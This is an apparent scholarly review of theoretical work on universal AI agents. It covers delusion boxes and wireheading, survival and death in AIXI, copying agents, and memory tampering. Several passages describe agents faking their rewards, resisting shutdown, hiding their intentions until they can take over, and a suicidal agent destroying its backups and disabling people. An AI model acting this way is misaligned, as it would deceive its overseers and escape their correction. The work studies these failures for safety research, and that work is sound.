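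Ring and Orseau compare the reward-driven agent to a human drug user, except that the agent's thinking is unimpaired and it can still see. It overwrites only its reward and leaves the camera image unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the image itself, so they can no longer see their surroundings.

### When the environment can overwrite the code

The agents so far risk nothing by deluding themselves, because nothing can happen to them while they do it. Ring and Orseau next moved the code into the inner environment. An action now has three parts, $\langle d_t, a^e_t, c'_t \rangle$, where $c'_t$ is the program the agent would like to be next. The environment returns $\langle o''_t, c_t \rangle$, where $o''_t$ is the output of the box and $c_t$ is the program that the outside oracle will actually run. Because the two programs can differ, the agent uses $c_t$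 to calculate value and has to forecast what the environment might turn it into.

Orseau and Ring define a survival agent as a baseline for the other agents. Its utility is 1 at each step when its current code equals its original code $c_0$ and 0 otherwise, and it counts all steps equally within a moving window. It can't fake this utility with the box, because the box rewrites only the observation and the code is returned separately. Knowledge is useful to it only for foreseeing danger.

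Statement 5 is about an environment where deletion is a punishment. Action 1 leaves the agent alone, while action 0 deletes its program for one step and restores it on the next. Suppose the agent's window is 100 steps long. In this environment, trying action 0 loses the agent one step of utility. In any other environment, trying it could gain at most 100 steps, by teaching the agent how to avoid an immediate and lasting deletion. So once the agent's belief in the punishing environment passes 100/101, or about 99%, the expected loss from another trial exceeds the expected gain, and the agent stops trying. If action 0 later becomes harmless or even necessary, the agent won't discover this.

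In most worlds the survival agent would leave the delusion box alone, since false observations don't help it avoid danger. But an environment might attack every agent that doesn't use the box, and then the best survival agent would use it.

### Why the reward-driven agent turns into a survivor

Statement 6 says that the optimal reward-driven agent is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue for it in a special case, which has these conditions:

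- The agent's code can only ever be its original program or a simpleton that always takes action 0, keeps itself as its own successor and makes the box show 0.
- The delusion box exists, and the inner environment can't read the program the agent gives it.
- The observation has enough room to carry everything from the inner environment, including the true reward, next to the faked reward.
- Both agents already know the true environment.
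- Both agents count the same future steps equally.

If the code is intact, the agent sets the box to show a reward of 1, because a lower reward would not be optimal. A reward of 1 also implies that the code is intact, because a simpleton would receive 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is in place, which matches the survival agent's utility function.

Suppose that delivering parcels earns a true reward of 0.6 per step, with a one in a thousand risk per step that an accident wipes the agent's program. Staying in the depot earns nothing and is safe. Without a box, 100 steps of deliveries are worth about 57 and 100 steps in the depot are worth 0, so the agent delivers. With a box, the agent receives 1 per step wherever it is, as long as its program is intact. Deliveries are then worth about 95 and the depot 100, so the agent stays in the depot.

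Ring and Orseau define survival by the code at the present step, but their argument uses the code one step earlier, so the two utility functions differ at the edge of the window. The survival agent also has no reason to set the box to 1. The two agents treat the inner environment the same way, but their complete actions could differ.

The condition on the simpleton matters more. In the special case, the reward-driven agent protects its code only because its replacement would switch the reward to 0. If the replacement left the box showing 1, the agent would lose nothing by being replaced, for the same reason that it accepts the Simpleton Gambit. A designer could in principle keep such an agent from resisting shutdown by making sure that a shutdown never lowers the reward it expects.

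Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would behave similarly and become identical in the limit. Their Statement 5 makes this doubtful, because a learning survival agent and AIXI can both stop exploring too soon, and nothing guarantees that they stop at the same point. The equivalence convincingly explains what a reward-driven agent has reason to do once it understands its situation, but it doesn't establish that the agent will reach that understanding.

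*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar argument without the formal model. If an AI maximises all its future reward and can tamper with that reward, its best policy includes preventing humans from turning it off or ending the tampering. It would also have to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take over. This adds deception to Ring and Orseau's account. Like theirs, the argument depends on the reward stopping when humans step in.

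The goal-seeking agent is harder to predict. It may need to watch the inner environment to stay alive, and it can't do that while the box is showing it a fake success. Ring and Orseau expect it either to reach a safe state before using the box, which it could do by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, or to pursue the real goal if that isn't dangerous. Their simpleton for the prediction-seeking agent passes the inner environment's output through unchanged, which would cause a long series of wrong predictions, so this agent also has a reason to keep its code. It faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", because it has to look at the world to live longer, but looking causes prediction errors.

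The knowledge-seeker has to protect its code too, since a simpleton doesn't run clever experiments. For Statement 7, Ring and Orseau replace the knowledge-seeker with a related agent that scores 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction. If this agent is surprised, its code must be intact, because they assume that a modified agent would see only predictable zeros. But intact code doesn't guarantee a surprise. The agent still has to look for one, and survival is only a means to finding it. The paper prints the two implication arrows backwards, but its reasons for them are clear. The argument is about the substitute agent, though the same reasoning seems to apply to the original.

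### Would a knowledge-seeker make a good general AI?

Ring and Orseau end by suggesting that, of the designs they compared, the knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general AI. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) later reported that knowledge-seekers are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments, which means that the value they achieve converges to the best achievable. AIXI, which is driven by reward, has no such guarantee. Ring and Orseau only expected their conclusions about informed agents to carry over to learning agents, and that expectation is now better supported for the knowledge-seeker than for the reward-driven agent.

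The guarantee is less useful to an agent that can die. Aslanides points out that once an agent is in a trap it cannot escape, every policy is asymptotically optimal, because none can do better from there. An agent that learns by trying everything will eventually try the action that turns it into a simpleton. Ring and Orseau say the threat of death makes their knowledge-seeker "somewhat more timorous", but timidity stopped the survival agent from exploring.

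The 2011 agent's weakness for noise comes from seeking entropy, that is, observations that are hard to predict. Its repaired successor, the information-seeking agent, looks for observations that will change its beliefs. If it gives each hypothesis $\nu$ the weight $w_\nu$, and $\xi$ is the weighted average of their predictions, the information it expects from an action is

$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi),$$

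where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose every hypothesis says that a pixel of static is a fair coin toss. Then each $\nu$ equals $\xi$ and the sum is zero, although an entropy-seeker would count one bit for every look. If two equally likely hypotheses predict opposite results for an experiment, the sum is one bit, and the agent runs it.

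Real learning programs have had trouble with noise too. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an experiment in which Burda and colleagues gave a noisy television, and a button to change the channel, to an agent that sought prediction errors. The agent learned its task much more slowly, though agents sometimes still succeeded. Metoyer also cites Viteri and colleagues, who built an environment in which maximising information gain is an inefficient way to acquire information.

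The larger objection to the knowledge-seeker is that nobody can tell it what to do. Its goal is hard to fake, which is a real advantage and the reason it passes Ring and Orseau's test. But it has no reward channel, so an owner who wants parcels sorted has no way to ask. It is also interested in every part of its environment, including the people in it, as things to experiment on. Few people would want a general-purpose machine like this, even if it worked exactly as designed. Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin who later also gave MIRI as an affiliation, argued more mildly that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is very specialised and that designers need a remedy that works for many goals.

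### Hibbard's reply: score the model, not the observation

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed defining utility on the agent's beliefs about the world. For example, he can't see his dogs, but he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. A film of happy dogs wouldn't make him more content, because he knows that films are make-believe.

In his design the agent first infers the single most probable program $q_0$ that explains its history. A program of this kind has internal states, such as where the dogs are. The utility of a history $h$ is then an average over the internal state histories $z$ that could lie behind it:

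$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

In one of his two worked examples, the agent's sensor shows a true-or-false variable in the environment that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matched the variable. By watching, it can know the value on three steps out of four and must guess on the other, so it averages 0.875. It also has a delusion box, which can make its sensor show anything. If it keeps the box on, it loses track of the variable and its expected score falls to 0.5, so it keeps watching instead. An agent scored on matching its sensor reading would use the box to make the reading match its action every time, and would average 1.

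Hibbard describes his evidence as a demonstration by example rather than a proof for a broad class of agents. He also notes that the agent avoids the box because it needs fresh observations, and that in a deterministic world it stops needing them once its model is right. It would then have no reason to delude itself, but no particular reason to keep observing either.

The harder problem is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The function must contain a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent must find something in its learned model that fits. If nothing fits, or several things do, the method fails. In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepted that the model must be accurate but thought this a poor objection, because an agent with a bad model has simpler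 problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair reply for gross errors, but not for a model that is good in general and vague about what John Smith's health consists of.

Hibbard's theorem about self-modification assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, so none of this applies to agents that others can rewrite. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) considers a different loophole, in which an agent whose rewards come from people changes the people instead of its sensors. His rule compares how people would rate the same events before and after an action. If their rating would rise from 0.4 to 0.9, the agent gives the action a value of zero. He offers three versions of the rule, the strictest of which forbids an increase at any later time. He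 finds it hard to imagine a proof that the rule would prevent such manipulation, and suggests estimating the probability that it would.

### Learning the goal from a reward that may be false

Hibbard's agent needs a hand-written utility function, whereas a reward-driven agent only needs someone to give it rewards. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep this convenience while removing the incentive to fake rewards. In their model, a person or program with the true utility function observes the state of the world $s$ and issues an honest reward. A delusion function, which is part of $s$, can alter that reward before the agent sees it. The agent treats the reward it sees as evidence about the true utility function, which it tries to maximise.

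On its own this does not help, because the agent can choose its evidence. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as a plain reward maximiser does. In their example, a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that assigns −1 to losing, and probability 1/3 to one that assigns +1. Both assign 0 to a neutral outcome. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it will conclude that the second function is correct, since only that one assigns 1 to a loss. It values this plan at 1 and the neutral outcome at 0, so it chooses to lose.

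Their remedy is to restrict the agent's choices. The agent has two ways of predicting a reward. One, $B(r \mid s)$, predicts what its sensor will show. The other, $C(r \mid s)$, predicts what an honest judge would give, averaged over the utility functions it considers possible. An action is permitted only if the two agree in every state it might lead to. With the sensor fixed at 1 after a loss, $B$ gives a reward of 1 with certainty and $C$ gives it a probability of 1/3, so the plan is out. Everitt and Hutter then prove that for permitted actions the value reduces to

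$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s),$$

in which the reward no longer appears. Losing is now worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, and the agent prefers the neutral outcome. The designer doesn't need to list the actions that count as tampering, because the mismatch between the two predictions reveals them.

They also ran a toy experiment with 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor conditions: honest, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at the maximum of 3. The agent could move to any state. The reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent formed its beliefs about the utility functions from two states whose sensors were known to be honest, and under most settings its permitted actions led only to states with honest sensors.

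The theorem has a real proof, unlike most claims in the 2011 paper, but it covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The designer has to supply two sets of beliefs that agree wherever the sensor is working properly, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this in general. Some faults also pass the test, such as a sensor stuck at 0 in the neutral outcome, where a working sensor would also show 0. The agent has no incentive to break its sensor, but it may still do so by accident, or someone else may break it.

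They also found a gap in Hibbard's argument. The argument works if the utility function ignores the state of the delusion box, but a function defined on the state of the world could also give high utility to states in which the sensor reads 1. An agent with that function would fake its reward too. An agent that learns its goal from rewards can never rule this function out, because it fits every reward the agent will ever see. Everitt and Hutter suggest that giving the function a low starting weight might keep it harmless.

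### Experiments with agents that can tamper

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, listed the places where an agent could interfere with its reward. They drew a causal diagram of the agent's parts and looked for paths that end at the reward. If the reward depends directly on the state of the world, the agent has reason to change the reward signal or the reward function, but not its observations. If the reward depends on observations, the agent also has reason to change what its sensors deliver, or the rule that turns states into sensor readings. If the reward depends on beliefs, as in Hibbard's proposal, the agent also has reason to change the stored belief or the routine that updates it. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for believing the room is tidy gains nothing by closing its eyes, but it could gain a lot by editing the memory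 address that holds the belief.

They tested the first four of these with the AIXIjs software, which runs a rough approximation of AIXI in small grid worlds. The grids were between 7 and 20 squares wide and contained walls, small penalties for moving and a dispenser that sometimes gave a reward. The agent knew the layout apart from the dispenser's position. Stepping on a blue tile triggered the tampering, which differed between versions. It fixed the reward signal at its maximum, made every state count as the best one, made the agent see reward dispensers all around it, or altered the observation rule to the same effect. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently stepped on the tile, while those that planned only a short way ahead sometimes did not.

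The result agrees with Statement 1, but the test was easy. In the reward-signal version, the tile gave a reward of about $10^{16}$, far more than the dispenser, whereas Ring and Orseau's box gives at most 1. The agent also started with a map, so the runs are better evidence about planning depth than about whether an agent would discover such an opportunity for itself. The 2011 argument assumes that it would. No agent in these runs tampered with a belief, so the predicted weakness in Hibbard's proposal remained untested.

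Metoyer tested the opposite case, in which cheating yields less reward than doing the task. The agents had three artificial needs that grew over time, and relieving a need was rewarding. This reward could total at most 0.75 per episode. A button reset all the needs at once. Metoyer calculated, on 200 sample layouts, that an agent could earn more than 0.75 by also completing the task, so the best policy presses the button once or twice and then completes the task. Agents trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, did not learn this policy. In a task that required fetching a key and opening a door, 71 of 80 training runs succeeded without the button and 2 of 80 with it.

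Ring and Orseau's arguments all concern what an agent would do if it calculated well. Metoyer's agents calculated badly and behaved almost at random, unlike the calculated self-delusion in the 2011 paper, but they still failed to do their task. They did it again in every run once each button press carried a penalty of 0.1, at which the best policy in Metoyer's small test grid no longer uses the button.

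## What counts as death for such an agent?

The survival agent's measure counts any edit to its code as death. Ring and Orseau define mortality more loosely, saying that an agent dies when its code changes so that it can no longer optimise its utility function. If somebody replaced the survival agent's program with a faster one that chose the same actions, the agent's score would drop to 0, but it would still be alive by the looser definition.

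To apply either definition, someone has to look at the program. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed one that needs only the observations. An agent dies, in their sense, when it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. The three tests disagree about some simple cases:

| Event | Can the program still pursue its utility? | Is the code the original? | Do observations continue? |
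|---|---|---|---|
| The agent becomes a simpleton | Dead | Dead | Alive |
| A faster program with the same behaviour replaces the agent's | Alive | Dead | Alive |
| The environment deletes the program for one step, then restores it | Dead for one step | Dead for one step | Alive |
| The environment falls silent and leaves the program intact | Alive | Alive | Dead |

Martin and colleagues kept AIXI outside its world. They didn't have to add death to the theory, because AIXI's semimeasure can assign observations a total probability of less than one, and they interpreted the shortfall as the probability of death.

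### Missing probability as a death state

Let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ the action just taken. If an environment $\nu$ gives each possible percept $e$ the probability $\nu(e \mid ha)$, the shortfall is

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha).$$

Martin and colleagues read $L_\nu$ as the probability that the agent dies at this step. A policy needs a history that ends in a percept to choose an action, so if no percept arrives, the interaction stops. The definition is very general because, for any sequence of death probabilities, one for each step, infinitely many semimeasures have exactly those shortfalls.

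AIXI doesn't know the true environment, so it uses the mixture $\xi$, and $L_\xi$ becomes its estimate of the chance that it is about to die. In the earlier example with three programs, one stuck in a loop, the shortfall was 1/4, so on this reading AIXI plans as if it had a 1/4 chance of dying at the next step.

Death could also be a state that the agent enters and never leaves. To model this, Martin and colleagues add a death percept with a reward of 0 to an environment $\mu$. The new environment $\mu'$ gives every ordinary percept the same probability as $\mu$ does and gives the death percept the probability $L_\mu$, so the probabilities add up to one. Once the death percept appears, it repeats forever, whatever the agent does.

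They then prove that every policy has the same value in $\mu$ and $\mu'$. The value is a sum over future steps of discounted reward times probability. At each step, the agent receives either an ordinary percept, which has the same probability in both models, or the death percept, which contributes $0$. The two sums are therefore equal, so a reward maximiser chooses the same actions in both environments.

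AIXI behaves as if it would receive zero reward forever after death, although no designer chose that value and it does not appear in the formula.

### How a change of reward scale makes the agent suicidal

Zero is the worst possible reward if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best possible if they run from −1 to 0. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, like the chess agent. Staying alive is worth 60 and dying at once is worth 0, so the agent stays alive. If we subtract 1 from every reward it earns while alive, it earns −0.4 per step. Staying alive is then worth −40 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die.

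In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because it adds the same total to every plan. Here the total depends on how long the agent expects to live. If $V(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$, then lowering every reward by $c$ gives

$$V_c(\pi) = V(\pi) - c \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, P(\text{alive at step } k).$$

For an agent that cannot die, the sum is 100 under every policy. For a mortal agent, the sum is 100 if the agent lives forever and 0 if it dies immediately, so the subtraction penalises long life. The agent in the example becomes suicidal once $c$ exceeds 0.6. If the designer adds an explicit death state and lowers its reward along with the others, death is worth −100 and the agent again prefers to live.

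Martin and colleagues prove the two extreme cases for the informed agent. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action certain to kill it immediately, as long as some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes an immediately fatal action whenever one is available. The theorems don't cover actions that only risk death, but the formula above does.

The result reveals a problem with the knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility, $-\rho(h)$, is always negative. If its designer puts that utility into the recursion unchanged, the agent does best by choosing an action after which it expects no observation. Adding 1 to every score, a seemingly cosmetic change, removes this incentive.

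Martin and colleagues suggest that a suicidal agent could serve as a tripwire, a safety device that stops an AI once it becomes dangerous. Other tripwire proposals require designers to specify what triggers the shutdown, and a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around it. An agent with negative rewards needs no specified trigger, because it will destroy itself once it is competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. Martin and colleagues admit that such an agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

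I doubt that the proposal to lower the rewards is as robust as it sounds. It removes the motive to resist shutdown, but an agent that earns −0.4 per step does best if its observations end permanently. People with a backup could restart it, so it would have a reason to destroy the backups first, and perhaps to disable the people.

### Why a survivor becomes surer that it will survive

The informed agent knows how dangerous its world is. AIXI has to learn this, and it can learn only from the steps it survives.

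Suppose an agent gives equal belief to two worlds that look exactly alike, except that one is safe and the other kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. After it has survived ten steps, its belief in the safe world is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9^{10}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.349} \approx 0.74.$$

After surviving twenty steps, the agent assigns a probability of 0.89 to being in the safe world, and after fifty steps, 0.995. Its estimated chance of dying at the next step starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.026 after ten steps. If it is in the deadly world, the actual risk is still 0.1 at each step.

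Martin and colleagues prove a general version. Any risky environment $\mu$ has a safe twin, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which scales up the probabilities of the percepts so that they add up to one. The twin predicts the same percepts in the same proportions, but in it the agent never dies. Each time the agent survives a step, the ratio of its belief in $\mu$ to its belief in the twin is multiplied by $1 - L_\mu$, so the ratio never rises. Only the agent's death would favour $\mu$, and the agent learns nothing from it. Even seeing the wreckage of a hundred similar robots doesn't help the agent tell the two hypotheses apart, because the twin predicts the wreckage equally well.

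They also prove that AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying on its actual path tends to zero, whatever the true risk. This limit has little practical meaning when the chance of dying is 0.1 per step, since only about one agent in 38,000 survives the first 100 steps. The step-by-step result matters more because it applies from the start.

How quickly the agent becomes confident that it is in the safe world depends on its prior. If the shortest description of the safe twin is 20 bits longer than that of the deadly world, the deadly world starts with about a million times as much weight. If the risk of death in the deadly world is 0.1 per step, the agent must survive about 132 steps before it considers the two equally likely. If the risk is 0.001, it must survive nearly 14,000.

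Surviving can make an agent more confident that a job is harmless, and this can change what it does. Suppose a safe job pays 0.6 per step and a second job pays 1 per step but may be deadly. With the same discounting as before, the safe job is worth 60. The second job is worth 100 if it is harmless and about 8 if it kills with probability 0.1 per step. If the agent considers these two cases equally likely, the second job has an expected value of 54, so the agent takes the safe job. Planning a short trial of the second job wouldn't help, because the agent could only learn that it had survived, which is a reason to continue. But if its owner makes it do the second job for three steps and it survives, its belief that the job is harmless rises to 0.58, the expected value passes 61, and the agent chooses to stay.

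This is a reason to expect the agent to be less cautious about risks it has already run, but it isn't evidence of faulty reasoning. If 1,000 agents start in each world, after ten steps about 1,000 will survive in the safe world and 349 in the deadly one. A survivor that puts its chance of being in the safe world at 74% is therefore right on average. But the agents that could have supplied contrary evidence are dead, so an observer who counts the deaths knows more than any survivor. Designers who want a cautious agent would have to supply that information from outside, either as a prior or as a hypothesis with no safe counterpart.

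Survival also doesn't make the agent careless about dangers it has avoided. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can walk on safely or jump off a cliff to certain death. It never jumps. Along its actual path, the true environment and the safe twin assign the same probabilities to what happens, so the agent's relative belief in the two doesn't change. The agent expects to live forever because it expects never to jump, but after a million steps it is still as unsure as it was at the start about whether the jump would kill it.

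### Is the missing probability really death?

Hutter later questioned the reading that he had helped to propose. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to coincide with a chance of death. The program stuck in a loop, for example, makes no prediction at all, so it doesn't predict that the agent will die.

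If the gap means that some hypotheses make no prediction, there are other ways to handle it. Solomonoff's normalisation ignores the programs that predict nothing and scales up the rest, so in the three-program case the next symbol is 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. Wyeth and Hutter are more interested in treating the gap as total ignorance. The missing quarter could belong to either symbol, so the probability of 0 is somewhere between 1/2 and 3/4, and the agent has no basis for a more exact figure.

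The choice matters, as an example of Wyeth and Hutter's shows. In their "perilous" environment, action 1 pays a reward of 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a probability of 1/2 of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3},$$

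so an agent that treats the shortfall as death picks action 1. If the agent normalises instead, the ending disappears from its forecast, action 2 is worth 2, and it picks action 2. If the danger is real, this agent has a 75% chance of being dead within two steps. If the gap came only from silent hypotheses, it is the cautious agent that loses, because it gives up half of its reward for nothing.

An agent that is ignorant about the gap still needs a rule for choosing. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability, which here amounts to assigning the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. They prove that, for discounted rewards, this gives AIXI's usual value function. With rewards between 0 and 1, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which is the death state again. The death and ignorance readings give different results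 if the rewards are shifted to run from −1 to 0. The worst continuation is then a reward of −1 forever, so every plan loses the same amount of value and the pessimistic agent doesn't become suicidal.

This complicates the tripwire, because a reward maximiser with negative rewards seeks out any action after which its hypotheses predict nothing further, whether or not the action would destroy it. If it survives, it discards those hypotheses and looks for another such action.

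Taking death literally also makes it harder to use utility functions other than reward, because designers must then assign a utility to every history that stops. In AIXI, each missing step counts as zero by default.

### Which copy is the agent?

So far there has been a single agent that either continues or doesn't, but software can also be copied or moved to another machine, and the original may then be erased. In two 2014 papers, *The Multi-slot Framework* and *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, Orseau asked what a universal agent would choose if offered this. He took the problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked whether the person who stepped out would be you if a machine scanned and dismantled your body, sent the information to a distant place and rebuilt it there. Both papers are in the proceedings of that year's AGI conference, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel,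 Orseau and Snaider, 2014).

In Orseau's model, the world contains numbered slots, which you can think of as computers or robot bodies, and each slot is empty or holds an agent. At every step the agents act, the environment copies some slots into others, and each resulting agent receives an observation. If the environment doesn't copy a slot anywhere, not even back to itself, the agent in it is deleted. The agents do not interact and don't know their slot numbers, so each must use its history to estimate which slot it is in. For simplicity, an outside oracle runs the agents, whereas in the 2012 space-time model the environment does the computing.

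AIXI maximises its future reward, but after a copy there are several futures, and Orseau found no single obvious way to say which of them belong to the agent. He concentrated on three definitions:

- The copy-centred agent counts the rewards of all its copies. Orseau calls it a "contentist", because it identifies itself with the information in its memory.
- The static slot-centred agent counts only what arrives in one fixed slot, much as a person might care about the balance of one bank account.
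- The dynamic slot-centred agent counts only what arrives in the slot it believes it occupies now. Both slot-centred agents are "locationists".

The copy-centred agent can't simply add up its copies' rewards, because their number could grow faster than discounting shrinks the rewards, and the sum would be infinite. Orseau therefore gives the copies made at each step equal shares of one unit of weight. If a known, deterministic environment copies the agent into a set $C$ of slots, and the agent knows its own slot, the value is

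$$V(ha) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} \big[\, r_j + \gamma V(h a o_j) \,\big],$$

where $o_j$ is the observation in slot $j$ and $r_j$ is its reward.

In the first experiment, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of $R'$, or let the environment cut it out of its slot and paste it into another for a reward of $R$. The informed copy-centred agent teleports whenever $R$ is larger than $R'$. The informed slot-centred agents stay whenever $R'$ is above zero, however large $R$ is, because they place no value on a reward in another slot.

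In the second experiment, the environment makes the copy first and deletes the original one step later. The new copy receives $R$, while the original receives 0 and then disappears. If the copy-centred agent always accepts, half the weight goes to the doomed original at each step, and the value satisfies

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}(R + \gamma V) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0, \quad\text{so}\quad V = \frac{R}{2-\gamma}.$$

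Never accepting is worth $R'/(1-\gamma)$. The agent accepts only if

$$R > R' \, \frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which means that the reward for teleporting must be more than 11 times the reward for staying when $\gamma = 0.9$, and more than 101 times when $\gamma = 0.99$. If no reward can exceed 1, the more patient agent refuses whenever staying pays as much as 0.01 per step.

If the original lives one step longer before it is deleted, the agent teleports only for a hundredfold improvement, rather than for any improvement at all. This difference seems to reflect the weighting more than anything about identity. Orseau calls the equal shares an arbitrary choice, and a rule that shared the weight only among copies still alive two steps later would treat the two procedures almost alike. Orseau's rule also keeps the value of death at zero. Suppose that staying and teleporting both give a reward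 of 0.6 and $\gamma = 0.99$. Staying is worth 60 and repeated teleporting about 0.59, so the agent stays. If every reward is lowered by 1, including the original's last one, staying is worth −40 and teleporting about −1.4, so the agent chooses to be copied and deleted at every step.

Ordinary AIXI has no concept of copies. Orseau shows that, with enough experience of either experiment, it chooses whichever action gives the larger reward, even if the difference is tiny. In its records, past trades ended with it receiving the reward, because only the copies that received the reward remain to consult them. Orseau calls this a kind of anthropic effect, meaning that the evidence is biased because only survivors can collect it. A worker who survives a deadly job may still die the next time, but AIXI always has a successor that collects the reward, so whether it is making a mistake depends on whether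 the deleted original also counts as AIXI.

Learning agents can't settle that by observation, since no copy ever observes the others. The copy-centred learner behaved like its informed counterpart only after Orseau restricted it to hypotheses in which copying happens. Orseau also constructs a world in which every agent is copied into two slots at each step, with one copy seeing 0 and the other 1. After ten steps there are 1,024 agents, one for each possible sequence of ten observations, so no agent's experience can count against this hypothesis. The hypothesis does no harm to planning, because it predicts the same observations after every action.

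One odd result concerns a learning agent that cares only about one fixed slot and has to guess whether it is in that slot. Suppose that staying and teleporting give the same reward, and that somebody forces the agent to follow a fixed routine for long enough. The agent counts only the hypotheses in which it has always been in its own slot, and nearly all the remaining probability is on those in which continuing the routine keeps it there. Breaking the routine might put it in a slot it doesn't care about. The agent therefore follows the routine forever, even if the routine is to teleport at every step.

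## Can an agent trust a memory that the world can change?

The agents in Orseau's copying experiments could be wrong about which slot they were in, but their histories were accurate. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring instead let the environment rewrite the agent's entire memory, but not its program. Human memories can change in similar ways, by accident when a car crash causes amnesia, or on purpose through suggestion or drugs. Orseau and Ring asked whether an agent with unlimited computing power could detect that its memory had been changed.

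### True and counterfeit histories

In the memory paper, the environment returns an entire history in each cycle instead of a single observation, and this becomes the agent's memory:

$$m_1 = \lambda, \qquad m_{t+1} := o_t$$

Here $\lambda$ is the empty string and $m_t$ is the memory from which the agent chooses its action at step $t$. An honest environment returns the old memory with the latest action and observation added, but other environments can return anything. The first agents in the paper plan as if $m_t$ accurately recorded the past.

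A history is true if it meets two conditions at every step: it has exactly one entry for each past step, and it begins with the whole of the previous memory. Any other history is counterfeit. The agent can't test this directly, because it has only its present memory and nothing to compare it with. It can test two weaker properties:

- A history is policy-consistent if the recorded actions are the ones the agent's policy would have chosen, given the recorded observations.
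- A history is watch-consistent if it has as many entries as there have been real steps. The agent can check this if it has a watch that the environment can't alter.

The two-lever agent from earlier tries the right lever once and then stays with whichever lever gives more reward. The table shows four memories the agent might have after three steps if the right lever's true reward is 0.

| Memory (lever and reward) | True? | Policy-consistent? | Watch-consistent? |
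|---|---|---|---|
| Right 0, left 0.5, left 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right 1, left 0.5, left 0.5 | No | No | Yes |
| Right 0, left 0.5 | No | Yes | No |
| Right 1, right 1, right 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

The second memory illustrates Orseau and Ring's first theorem, that an agent can prove some memories have been altered. The environment changed only an observation, but the agent can detect this because the recorded actions show it leaving a lever that gave a reward of 1, which it would never have done. In the fourth memory, the environment also changed the actions to match, so the agent accepts the memory as genuine and keeps pulling a lever that gives no reward.

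Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, modified learning programs to run the same test. Their environments can simulate the agent in invented situations and base its reward on what it would do there. An agent with their "reality check" compares the recorded actions with its own policy and, if any differ, repeats one fixed action from then on. They added the check to DQN and PPO, two standard learning algorithms, and ran them on a pole-balancing task. In one version, the agent lost reward if it acted differently than it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. The check significantly improved both algorithms' performance.

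In those environments, only simulated copies receive false histories, so the real agent never freezes. An agent whose real memory the environment can change would be worse off with this check, because a single wrong action written into its history could make it a simpleton.

### How an environment can erase steps unnoticed

The environment can also alter the memory without inventing any actions. In Orseau and Ring's second theorem, it records events accurately for $N$ steps, then deletes the last $N/2$ entries, changes the last remaining observation, and starts again. With $N = 10$, the memory gains ten entries and loses five in each round. After 1,000 steps, the environment has altered the memory 100 times, and the memory holds only about 500 entries.

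Every version passes the policy check because the agent took each surviving action in response to observations that are still in the record, and the changed observation comes after the last of those actions. This method works against any deterministic policy, and the environment doesn't need to predict anything.

Changing the agent's memory also gives the environment information. The environment sees how the agent behaves after the original observation, erases the agent's memory of it, and then sees how the agent behaves after a different one. Alexander and colleagues point out that rewinding an ordinary environment wouldn't achieve this, because the agent would still remember the first attempt.

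An agent with a reliable watch can detect that its memory has been changed, because the watch shows 1,000 steps while the memory shows 500. For the change to go undetected, the environment has to supply a history of the right length, including all the actions the agent would have taken.

### Which agents can be fooled without limit?

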